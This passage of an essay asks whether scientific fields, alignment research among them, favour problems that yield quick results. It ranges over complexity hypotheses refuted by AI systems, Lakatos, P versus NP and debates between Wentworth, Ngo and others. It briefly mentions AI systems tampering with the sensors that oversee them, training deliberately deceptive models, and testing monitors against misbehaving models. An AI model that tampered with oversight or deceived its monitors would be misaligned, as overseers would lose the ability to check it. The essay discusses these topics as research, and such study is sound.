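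Some of this has a less troubling explanation. An outsider who expects a brilliant laboratory to solve the next problem first has a good reason to work on something else, whether or not its scientists welcome new ideas. The stars who died youngest also accounted for most of the effect, which doesn't fit the idea that old scientists were clinging to outdated theories. And the newcomers' total output did not rise, because they wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of elsewhere, so science as a whole may not have gained.

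The study identifies a way for a field to miss good ideas even when there is no shortage of projects. The outsiders had workable experiments and started on them when the star was gone. Showing that a view was neglected for lack of projects therefore requires checking whether a powerful person also held it back.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

If these pressures had grown stronger over the decades, science might have become more conservative. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a similar trend across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

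Park, Leahey and Funk's index depends on what later papers cite. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, something in its reference list, or both. Six cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the older references. The score is the six that cite only the paper minus the two that cite both, divided by all ten, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that every later paper cited the paper and none of its references, and −1 that every one cited both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad area of science they examined.

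In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues objected that many papers in such databases have no recorded references, often because the records are incomplete. Later papers can't be found citing references that aren't recorded, so any of these papers that gets cited scores 1, the maximum. In a hypothetical example, if a fifth of early papers have no recorded references and the others average 0.02, the overall average is about 0.22. If better records later reduce that fifth to a fiftieth, the average drops to 0.04, an apparent fall in disruptiveness of about 80 per cent, although the other papers' scores haven't changed.

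Holst's group found that most of the decline disappeared once they removed such papers. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remained even when they applied their critics' exclusions, and that the critics' database had far more missing references than theirs. The size of the decline is therefore in doubt, and the original figure of more than 90 per cent is not safe to rely on. Even if the decline were undisputed, we couldn't tell from it whether reviewers and funders were the cause, since citation habits have changed and the number of papers has grown enormously.

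### Novel projects and missing ones

Researchers can measure novelty only in written work. Boudreau and colleagues used the keywords of proposals, and Wang and colleagues used the references in papers. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) compares the text of funded education proposals with earlier ones. A scientist whose view suggests no experiment has no proposal to submit, so none of these studies could have included that scientist.

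A familiar view can also lack projects. Neural networks were well known in American AI by the mid-1960s, but nobody knew how to train a second layer. Some novel ideas do offer projects. Capecchi's reviewers thought his idea was very unlikely to work, but he knew which experiments to do and got strong results within four years.

A researcher with an unfamiliar but workable idea needs reviewers who will accept a high chance of failure, or a grant that lasts until the results come in. A researcher with no workable project has nothing yet for even a sympathetic reviewer to approve. Long grants to people instead of projects might help by paying for the years it takes to find a first experiment. But HHMI, whose investigators averaged nearly six papers a year, has not tested this on researchers who had nothing to publish.

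## Is a lack of workable projects a sign that a view is wrong?

A researcher may be unable to find a project for a view only because they lack an instrument or money, or because the view is false. False ideas often don't lead to productive research, so a field that drops views without projects could be responding sensibly to evidence, and losing some correct views could be a side effect of a good way to screen out false ones.

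### The case for following tractability

Workable projects give researchers a way to find out whether they are wrong. The laboratories that built language models too large for their data discovered the mistake within two years, because they could train more models and measure the results. A researcher who is wrong about a question that no experiment can test may stay wrong for a whole career.

Work on easy problems also produces tools for hard ones. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University studied fruit flies from about 1910, partly because flies are cheap and produce a new generation in about two weeks. In 1913 his student Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of several genes on a fly chromosome from how often flies inherited them together. Seventy years later geneticists used the same principle to find roughly where the gene for Huntington's disease lies. A biologist who had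 started with Huntington's disease in 1910 would probably have made no progress.

Most views that suggest no test don't deserve much attention, because anyone can invent any number of them. If one in fifty is correct, a funder who supports all fifty pays for 49 wrong ones and cannot tell which one to keep.

These are good reasons for choosing tractable work, but not all of them are reasons to believe a view. Flies were a sensible choice for Morgan whatever he thought about human disease. A lack of projects is evidence against a view only if true views lead to visible work more often than false ones.

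### Lakatos on progress and decline

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge whether a line of research, which he called a research programme, is going well. Researchers in a programme keep a "hard core" of central claims and adjust their auxiliary assumptions when a result conflicts with their predictions. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position.

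For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its members only explain away bad results afterwards. The same kind of adjustment can succeed in one case and fail in another. Astronomers found Neptune after proposing an unseen planet to explain oddities in Uranus's orbit, but when they proposed another to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, nobody ever found it.

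This supports a version of the tractability rule, but Lakatos was counting successful predictions, and a programme can produce many papers without making any successful predictions. He also didn't think that a degenerating programme must be false. William Prout suggested in 1815 that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him, and more careful measurements confirmed the figure. In the twentieth century, chemists learned that ordinary chlorine is roughly three-quarters atoms of weight 35 and one-quarter atoms of weight 37. Prout's idea was nearly right, although it was reasonable for a chemist to give up on it in 1860.

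Lakatos concluded that a scientist can rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they are honest about its record, though journals and funders can rationally refuse to support it. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit can't be used to decide when to stop. His objection seems correct, and it is a reason to try to answer the question quantitatively.

### How much should a silent year count?

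Suppose a view starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true. A true view of this kind produces visible output in 10 per cent of years, and a false one in 5 per cent. A year with no output therefore has a 90 per cent chance if the view is true and a 95 per cent chance if it is false, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the view is true by 0.90/0.95. The probability that it is true falls to about 49 per cent after one year without output and about 37 per cent after ten.

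If a true view has a yearly chance *t* of producing output and a false view has a yearly chance *f*, then *n* years without output multiply the odds that the view is true by ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*))^*n*. How much the odds change depends heavily on *t* and *f*.

| Yearly chance of output if true | If false | Probability after 1 silent year | After 10 silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 34% | 0.2% |
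| 10% | 5% | 49% | 37% |
| 2% | 1% | 49.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% | 63% |

A decade without results practically disproves a view that should have produced one every other year, but it is very weak evidence against a view that was always going to be slow. In the last row, false views produce more results than true ones, as careless research did compared with careful research in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, so a lack of results raises the probability that the view is true.

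The calculation also assumes that researchers work on the view every year. If they do so in only one year out of ten, the 10 and 5 per cent rates fall to 1 and 0.5 per cent, and ten years without a workable project lower the probability that the view is correct only to 49 per cent. The calculation treats each year as independent evidence, too. If the same missing instrument blocks the work every year, the tenth year without a project adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

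A lack of workable projects is good evidence against a view when capable people have searched hard for them and would have found some by now if the view were true. Both conditions are difficult to check from inside a field, and the field's own habits affect whether capable people search hard.

### A question that waited 29 years for an experiment

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. The theory allows two particles to be linked so that measuring one lets you predict the result of measuring the other, however far apart they are. Einstein and his colleagues concluded that the distant particle must have had the property all along, and that the theory leaves it out. Physicists call such missing properties hidden variables.

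Niels Bohr replied within months, and most physicists went back to calculating. Many also believed that the mathematician John von Neumann had proved hidden variables impossible. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out the gap in his proof in 1935, but this had very little effect. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that worked, but it predicted the same results as ordinary quantum mechanics, so it gave experimenters nothing new to test.

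John Bell, whose main job was in particle and accelerator physics at CERN, found a difference that could be measured in 1964. In the version that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969, each particle meets one of two detector settings and gives a result of +1 or −1. Suppose the results are fixed in advance and neither depends on the setting at the other end. Call the first particle's two possible results *A* and *A′* and the second's *B* and *B′*, and consider

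*A*(*B* + *B′*) + *A′*(*B* − *B′*)

If *B* and *B′* are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2 (about 2.83). Clauser and Stuart Freedman's 1972 experiment of this kind agreed with quantum mechanics, and later experiments closed the loopholes. Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work.

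In 1935, someone might have given even odds to the view that an experiment could bear on Einstein's question. Applying the 10 and 5 per cent rates would have lowered their estimate to 17 per cent by 1964. That estimate would have misled them, because so few people were looking for such an experiment.

But a neglected question can be worth pursuing even if the view behind it is wrong. The experiments went against the kind of hidden variables Einstein wanted, and against what Clauser had hoped to find. Physicists who ignored the dissenters in the 1950s kept a correct theory but missed a good question that later became part of the basis for quantum cryptography.

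Having a project didn't immediately end the neglect, either. Clauser never got a permanent post as a physics professor, and when Aspect brought Bell a plan for a better experiment, Bell first asked whether Aspect had a permanent job.

### Continental drift had plenty of projects

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), a study of American earth science, the historian Naomi Oreskes disputes the usual account that geologists rejected his idea for lack of a mechanism. She notes that geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them, and that drift had candidate mechanisms. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested in the late 1920s that slow currents of hot rock carried the continents along.

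Continental drift also offered workable projects. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, went to South America in 1923 with money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington and found rock layers that closely matched the ones he knew at home. Surveyors could look for movement by measuring longitudes by radio and repeating the measurements some years later. Those surveys could not have settled much, because Wegener expected Greenland to move metres a year and continents move only centimetres, but nobody knew the true rate when the surveys started.

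Oreskes explains the rejection of continental drift mainly by how American geologists thought science should be done. They valued keeping several hypotheses in play and distrusted Wegener because he seemed to start with one theory and then look for support. Drift also conflicted with a model of how the Earth's crust floats, which American surveyors had adopted partly because it made their calculations manageable. This resembles the suspicion about productive false views, since an assumption adopted partly for convenience became a reason to reject drift, although drift also offered workable projects.

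Continental drift won acceptance in the 1960s through evidence from the sea floor. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned in 1963 that if new crust forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as a pair of matching stripes, one on each side of the ridge. By 1966 ships' measurements had shown the stripes clearly, and most geologists accepted drift within a few years, though they still had no agreed account of what drives the plates. Lakatos would have called this progressive. The case is a poor example of a view that lost for lack of projects, and it suggests that having projects may not be enough to save a view.

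### String theory, where the work goes on without tests

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings, in the hope of describing gravity and quantum mechanics together. It has given theorists a great deal of work since the mid-1980s, but it is hard to test by experiment. Strings would most naturally appear at energies about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider reaches, and one common estimate is that the theory allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes.

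The physicist Lee Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that string theorists dominated hiring in American fundamental theory even though string theory had no confirmed predictions, and that young physicists with other ideas could not start careers as a result. Peter Woit made a similar complaint the same year in *Not Even Wrong*.

String theorists reply that a wrong idea would have failed by now. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used the theory to count the internal states of certain idealised black holes, and got exactly the entropy required by the earlier work of Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking. Juan Maldacena's 1997 conjecture, which relates a theory with gravity to one without it, gave physicists in other areas a new way to calculate. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, responded to Smolin and Woit that people work on the theory because it keeps producing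 results like these.

These achievements show that the mathematics is deep and consistent, but they are weaker evidence about nature. If a theory this rich would yield papers every year whether or not it described the world, someone who gave it a 50 per cent chance of being true should still give it 50 per cent after forty productive years. Only successes that a false theory would probably not have had can raise that probability. The black hole result may be one of them, although it matched another calculation, not a measurement.

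The philosopher Richard Dawid has defended string theory by arguing that physicists have searched for an equally good alternative and not found one, which suggests that few exist. His argument also treats a lack of results as evidence, in this case the lack of an equally good rival. It therefore has to assume that enough people were searching, and Smolin complains that they weren't.

### Hardness hypotheses that fell in a month

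Complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem, is a cleaner recent case. Researchers rarely know how to prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so for decades they assumed that a few well-studied problems were hard and worked out what followed. In October 2026, AI systems refuted several of these assumptions.

| Hypothesis | The problem | Time it said was necessary | Time the new algorithm takes |
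|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Do any three of *n* numbers add up to zero? | About *n*² | *n*^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | Find the shortest distance between every two of *n* points in a network | About *n*³ | *n*^2.9995 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | 3-SAT: can *n* true-or-false variables satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each? | 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero | 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) |

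The improvements are tiny in practice. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1.6 per cent smaller than *n*², before allowing for the enormous constants that such formulas leave out. But the 3SUM hypothesis ruled out any exponent below 2, so 1.9992 refutes it. In the ETH row, the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough *n* it drops below *cn* for every fixed *c*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the result also refutes a stronger version called SETH. Under SETH, as each condition is allowed more terms, the necessary time approaches 2^*n*, the time needed to try every combination.

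OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm gives no speed-up on any problem people could write down. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to trying every combination of values on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. People therefore could not have had any hint from practical experience with 3-SAT that ETH was false.

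Most of the papers built on these hypotheses prove that if ETH is true, then some problem takes at least a certain amount of time to solve. Such a theorem stays true when ETH turns out to be false, but it no longer implies anything about the problem. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the *Computational Complexity* post, points out that this doesn't make the conclusions false. One conclusion was that you can't find a group of *k* mutually connected points in a network much faster than by checking every group of *k*. That may still be right, but it now needs another argument.

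The proofs later helped researchers find faster algorithms, a use their inventors had not intended. To show that problem B is hard, researchers show how to turn any instance of A, which they assume is hard, into instances of B. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, note that such a reduction also gives an algorithm for A if B turns out to be easy. Years earlier, researchers had reduced both 3SUM and shortest paths to a problem about finding triangles in networks, as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Anthropic's model Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, and with small changes the old reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of other problems.

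Faster algorithms now exist for every problem that researchers had shown to be equivalent to 3SUM, but not for those they had shown only to be at least as hard. For example, whether a computer can find three points on a line among *n* points in substantially less than *n*² time is an open question again.

Researchers seem to have believed the hypotheses as well as used them, though not all of them equally. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, published a note he had written two years earlier. In it he called all three "widely believed" and said he believed them himself, mainly because many people had looked for better algorithms and failed. He also wished for stronger support, like that for 3-SAT. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for a vast class of other problems, which makes one seem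 less likely to exist. Only 15 to 20 problems were linked to 3SUM in this way.

SETH had more doubters. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that "we can't be completely confident" about it and similar assumptions, but that nobody was likely to disprove them soon. Paul Beame, a complexity theorist, said in a 2018 poll that a lot in the field depended on SETH and that it could plausibly be false. An abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* recommends ETH and SETH partly because they have many consequences whether they are true or false. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many researchers held each opinion.

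Alman and Vassilevska Williams now write that "the hypotheses were made to be tested", and they had tried to test them before. They mention in a footnote that they had attempted similar methods with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked was published in 1981, and the matrix algorithm they modified dates from 1982.

This false view offered many projects and survived for decades, as the suspicion about research fields would predict. It did much less damage than the heart drugs of the 1980s, because the theorems stated their assumption and the reductions kept their value. Its most likely harm was that it discouraged people from looking for algorithms. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which can make the reputation self-fulfilling.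 But people had not stopped trying. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a dozen papers from between 1976 and 2018 on speeding up shortest-path algorithms, all of which achieved only slight gains.

Years of failure to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM were evidence that none existed, but the strength of that evidence depended on how likely researchers were to find one. Suppose someone in 1995, when researchers first built a theory on the hardness of 3SUM, gave even odds that a faster algorithm existed and thought that, if it did, the field had a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year. By 2026 the probability that one existed would have dropped to 4 per cent. With a 3 per cent chance per year, it would have dropped only to 28 per cent. Confidence in the hypothesis therefore depended on confidence in the searchers, which can change quickly when the searchers do. Jacob Tsimerman of the University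 of Toronto, discussing another AI result in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

Three refutations in a month may still make the field's judgement look worse than it is. Fortnow observed in *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018) that a single algorithm is enough to show a problem is easy, while showing it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. False hardness hypotheses will therefore tend to be settled before true ones, whatever the proportion of each.

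### P versus NP, which many believe and few work on

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. If the two were equal, every problem with a quickly checked answer would also have a quickly found one. Nearly all specialists think P and NP differ, and the October results leave the question open. Fast algorithms for everything in NP would require a far larger improvement on 3-SAT, and the best known methods for the travelling salesman problem, for example, haven't changed.

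Few complexity theorists spend much time trying to prove that P and NP differ, because no known method comes close. The ambitious ones work on much easier separations between complexity classes. If fields stop believing what they can't work on, the belief that P and NP differ should have declined.

Belief that P and NP differ held steady over years in which Gasarch saw "little (no?) progress". Among respondents to his polls who chose a side, 87 per cent thought the two differ in 2002, 91 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. As a share of all respondents, the figure rose from 61 per cent to 83 and then 88 per cent, mostly because more than a fifth said they didn't know in 2002, while the 2019 online form didn't offer that option. The 2019 poll, published in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, had 124 respondents. Among those Gasarch knew to have thought seriously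 about the problem, 99 per cent thought P and NP differ.

Fortnow agreed in 2018 that a proof that P and NP differ was unlikely in the near future, but said that this "isn't a reason to think they are the same". Barak (2012) says in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that science can suffer from too much scepticism as well as too little. Ryan Williams, who has proved some of the best partial results, was less certain and put the chance that P equals NP at 20 per cent.

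The evidence for P ≠ NP is again largely a failed search. Scott Aaronson argues in *Reasons to believe* that when decades of research fail to find an object, and there was no prior reason to expect it, mathematicians usually do well to conjecture that it doesn't exist. He adds that industry has looked for fast algorithms too, with money at stake. One of his supporting points was that nobody knew a subexponential algorithm for an NP-complete problem (a problem in NP to which every other problem in NP reduces). The refutation of ETH has removed that point for 3-SAT, which makes his overall argument a little weaker but leaves the rest of it intact.

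P ≠ NP is an unusual case of a view without projects, because researchers have almost no way to test it but often use it. When they show that a practical problem is NP-complete, they rely on P ≠ NP to conclude that looking for a fast exact algorithm is a waste of time. This use probably helps to sustain the belief, and a view that nobody can test or use might fare worse.

In the same poll, András Salamon answered that P and NP differ, but said he aims to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if they were equal.

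## Does alignment research favour problems that yield quick results?

Unlike complexity theorists, who agree on what would count as a proof that P and NP differ, alignment researchers do not agree on what would count as solving their problem. Their agendas also differ widely in how soon a newcomer can produce results.

| Agenda | What its researchers do | A typical first project |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of goals, agents and reasoning, mostly without using present AI systems | Prove a theorem about an idealised agent |
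| Interpretability | Examine a trained network's internal workings to explain what it computes | Find the part of a small model that performs one task |
| Scalable oversight | Look for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, such as having two systems debate before a human judge | Run a small debate experiment |
| AI control | Design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them | Test whether a monitor catches a model told to misbehave |
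| Model organisms | Deliberately train models with a flaw, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it | Train and test one such model |

The last three belong to prosaic alignment, which assumes that companies will build powerful AI with methods like today's. Some researchers count interpretability as prosaic too.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who favours theory, bluntly argues that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy. He imagines two new graduates to show how this could happen. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its human supervisors have been fooled. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets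 some toy results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders, who can see his results but can't easily measure whether they have made humanity safer, keep paying him.

Wentworth doesn't think this selection through departures explains everything, so he adds the example of Carol, who changes direction without leaving. Carol, who is also interested in ELK, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She may later say that the easier problem is a useful step, but Wentworth thinks people like her most often don't consider whether it is, because everyone around them treats their work as useful.

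He also imagines the head of an AI company choosing between two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build AI. The other has a theory that, read generously, sometimes permits racing, so the company adopts that theory. Drug companies in the 1980s similarly funded cardiologists who already preferred the quick measure.

Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might still be the right ones, since his model implies only that selection favours them. He also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems. He links to earlier posts that argue for this and says that answering every agenda's defence would take hundreds of pages. His stories therefore offer a reason why the field would work on the wrong problems, but they don't show that it does. Bob's career, for example, would look the same if debate were the best approach anyone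 had. One critic in the comments thought Alice might have given up at the first apparent hurdle, because no theorem rules out a workable solution to ELK.

Some people in that discussion did recognise the pressure. One junior researcher said that short grants had kept them producing papers for longer than they thought sensible. Someone at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, hoped to find money for scholars to explore for a year or two without a six-month grant deadline. Two years later, a commenter on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) similarly complained that small grants and training programmes in AI control made newcomers start building things on their third day, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading. The commenter suspected that mentors would have welcomed the six weeks of reading, but that junior people were too nervous to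 ask.

### The case for looking where the light is

Wentworth's post appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose users review each year's notable posts about a year later. One reviewer gave the post minus four points and wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer thought the post was mostly a complaint by a lover of physics-style theory that other people had different taste. A second reviewer gave it plus four and found the account of Carol insightful, but doubted that good researchers need to aim at one big problem, and thought they could also follow their curiosity and try to understand how AI systems work.

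Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave the fullest reply by comparing alignment with AI itself. Experts on language and vision used to say that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so weren't progress towards real understanding. They were partly right, since even recent networks made mistakes in reasoning that people find easy, but networks still got further than the more direct approaches. Gao also estimated that at least 90 per cent of the papers at a big machine learning conference contribute nothing towards human-level AI, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast. Weak papers and bad incentives therefore can't show that a field has no good work.

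Wentworth answered that weak work was normal, but he worried that it was succeeding in attracting followers. Gao replied that the same had been true in AI, where hardly anyone noticed the first scaling laws for language models when they came out.

That is a fair description of the history, but AI had public results to correct the neglect, since anyone could see the ImageNet scores and, later, use ChatGPT. Alignment researchers can test their methods on today's models, and failed tests show them their mistakes. But they can't yet test whether the methods will hold for systems much more capable than people. If the first clear test is a catastrophe, it will come too late to redirect the field.

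Wentworth then conceded more than his post suggests. He exempted interpretability from the charge, saying it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as seemed to remain. Another critic of the field, arguing on his side, thought the whole field as it stood in 2024 would solve the real problems by working outwards from the easy ones, but only after a very long time.

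The dispute is largely about the deadline, and a short deadline doesn't clearly favour theory. One commenter argued that if powerful AI is five years away or less, companies won't have time to adopt a new approach, so only work on present methods can matter. Wentworth answers that most of this work won't carry over once AI systems have changed in ways nobody can yet predict. If both are right and powerful AI is that close, neither theory nor work on present methods will help much.

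Even if Bob has chosen well, too many researchers may be making the same choice. Kitcher's formula for dividing chemists between two methods can illustrate this. Suppose that with unlimited effort the empirical approach has a 50 per cent chance of success and theory has 10 per cent, and that of 300 researchers 285 do empirical work and 15 do theory. With *k* at 0.01 for both, one more empirical researcher adds about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of success, and one more theorist adds about 0.09. The next recruit should do theory, even though it is less promising, because so few people are working on it. But if theory's chance is only 2 per cent, the next recruit should do empirical work. The answer depends on how promising theory is, which the two sides disagree about.

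### Who can get traction?

Wentworth blames recruitment for the shortage of people working on hard problems. He says the main route into the field has been university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These clubs attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, but he thinks seeing a way into the core problems takes roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

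The MATS commenter disputed Wentworth's account of who enters the field. Only about 20 per cent of scholars in the last four or so MATS programmes had been undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Applicants came mostly through personal recommendations, posts on X and introductory courses, and student groups ranked sixth. These figures weaken Wentworth's account but don't quite refute it, because someone who joined a student club at nineteen and applied to MATS at twenty-five on a friend's recommendation would count as evidence against it.

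The claim about physicists has less evidence behind it. Wentworth cites the people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference, and his own attempts at training others, which convinced him that nothing replaces years of technical study. A commenter asked whether anyone had checked that physicists really make progress on the core problems, or whether they just stay stuck on them for longer. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, didn't want the conference used this way. He thinks theory is neglected and possibly crucial, but that it may arrive too late or fail while prosaic methods succeed.

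If Wentworth is right about physicists, the hard problems do offer near-term projects, but not to the people the field has been recruiting. His complaint would then be about hiring. If he is wrong, Alice was sensible to leave. A funder could test his claim fairly quickly by paying twenty physicists for two years.

Critics also point out that theorists have had years to show results and still don't agree on what the hard problems are. The lists that Wentworth links to differ from one another, and Paul Christiano once published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's list. A researcher who sticks to a hard problem may therefore spend a decade on the wrong one. One commenter guessed that such stubbornness had harmed the field as much as streetlighting. That guess is reasonable, although a decade without a breakthrough is weak evidence against an approach that only a handful of people have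 tried.

### From agent foundations to prosaic alignment

Much of the early theory came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and to agent foundations in 2013. As Ngo recounts, MIRI's Nate Soares described the institute's guiding question in 2015 as what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Researchers who ask this look for difficulties that would remain with unlimited computing power and a perfectly known environment, so how present AI systems work hardly matters.

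Around the same time, Christiano was developing the case for prosaic alignment. Ngo describes him as arguing against two groups. One thought nobody could do meaningful work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano answered that people might build it without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, in which case researchers could start work immediately on existing methods. The other group thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible, but Christiano didn't think anyone had shown this.

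His first answer is an argument about what to pursue, and it gave the field many projects. It also rested on a prediction that turned out well, since companies did build today's systems by enlarging and refining neural networks. Ngo, who is otherwise critical, says that events have vindicated Christiano on this. The field therefore moved towards a view that was both easier to work on and better supported by the evidence, so this case is a poor test of whether ease alone would have moved the field.

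Ngo thinks the argument left out a third possibility. Companies might build AI without understanding intelligence, but researchers might still need that understanding to align it. Agent foundations could therefore be necessary even if Christiano is right about how companies would build AI.

Theoretical work has also had failures. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, giving a personal view, said the agent foundations team had produced a lot of good research whose ideas spread widely, but that an ambitious project in 2020 and 2021, with many people on it, had led to essentially nothing. The employee still considered it the right bet. Widrow's group at Stanford got similarly stuck trying to train a second layer of a neural network.

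### Alignment work that also sold products

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a different explanation for the field's direction. Around 2018 researchers had three closely related proposals for scalable oversight. They then built a simpler first step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF made language models much more pleasant to use. It went into ChatGPT, and alignment researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic led similar work there. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, researchers never took the next step.

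Ngo blames a habit of justifying research by its expected consequences. If safety research needs capable models, building capable models can count as safety research. One OpenAI project taught a model to browse the web, on the argument that looking things up would make it more honest, and ChatGPT used much of that project's code. Researchers also argued that faster progress now would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo observes that they applied this argument to algorithms, then investment, then public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back. People inside the companies had money and prestige at stake in such arguments, and hardly anyone outside challenged them. Ngo includes himself among these insiders, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

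In Wentworth's story, Bob's work survives because it produces papers, but in Ngo's, the work that spread was also useful to companies. A tractable agenda could still lose out if no company had a use for it. Jan Kulveit, who belongs to a research group in Prague, replied with an example. In early 2023 his group saw several ways to make language models better at long tasks, but it didn't write them up because they would have sped up AI, and it carried on with theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has grown in 2026. Funders couldn't reward the group for papers it had decided not to write, just as the community in Gross and Bergstrom's model can't reward effort it doesn't see.

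Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the research. He thinks anyone studying debate should try RLHF first. Otherwise, if debate seemed to work, nobody would know whether the improvement came from the debating or from the human ratings it used. He agreed that he would have made most of Christiano's choices, and that if those choices made things worse, he ought to change his own. But he wanted the benefits counted as carefully as the harms. Ngo replied that this would mean comparing the present with histories that never happened, which he doesn't think anyone can do reliably.

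That reply weakens Ngo's case as well as Marks's. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, so his criticism depends on how people reasoned, and motives are hard for outsiders to judge. One commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton both left OpenAI for a small theory organisation, an unlikely move for people seeking money and status. Another noted that Yudkowsky had praised an early RLHF paper, mainly for measuring where the method fails. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

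In the replies, a commenter whose group had tested many safety benchmarks reported that scores on about half of them were highly correlated with general capability. On those benchmarks, a researcher can publish a quick improvement that would have come anyway with the next, stronger model.

Interpretability has its own version of this argument. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who look inside models now have to beat simpler methods on some chosen metric. It argues that they do the extra work of trying to understand the model, and then results on that metric determine which lines of research continue. Marks, by contrast, thinks practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real, and that people who trust their own sense of deep progress are likely to fall for intellectual fads.

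Another objection is that quick results, even when real, may add little. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that everyone can see, so a safety researcher who fixes one may only bring the fix forward by a year, and might have done more good on a problem nobody else had noticed. But a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for it to delay a product, and in that case having the fix a year earlier could matter a great deal.

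### Have researchers changed their minds?

Research effort has plainly shifted, but what researchers believed is harder to judge. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, but one total for one year can't show how people moved between agendas, let alone what they thought when they did.

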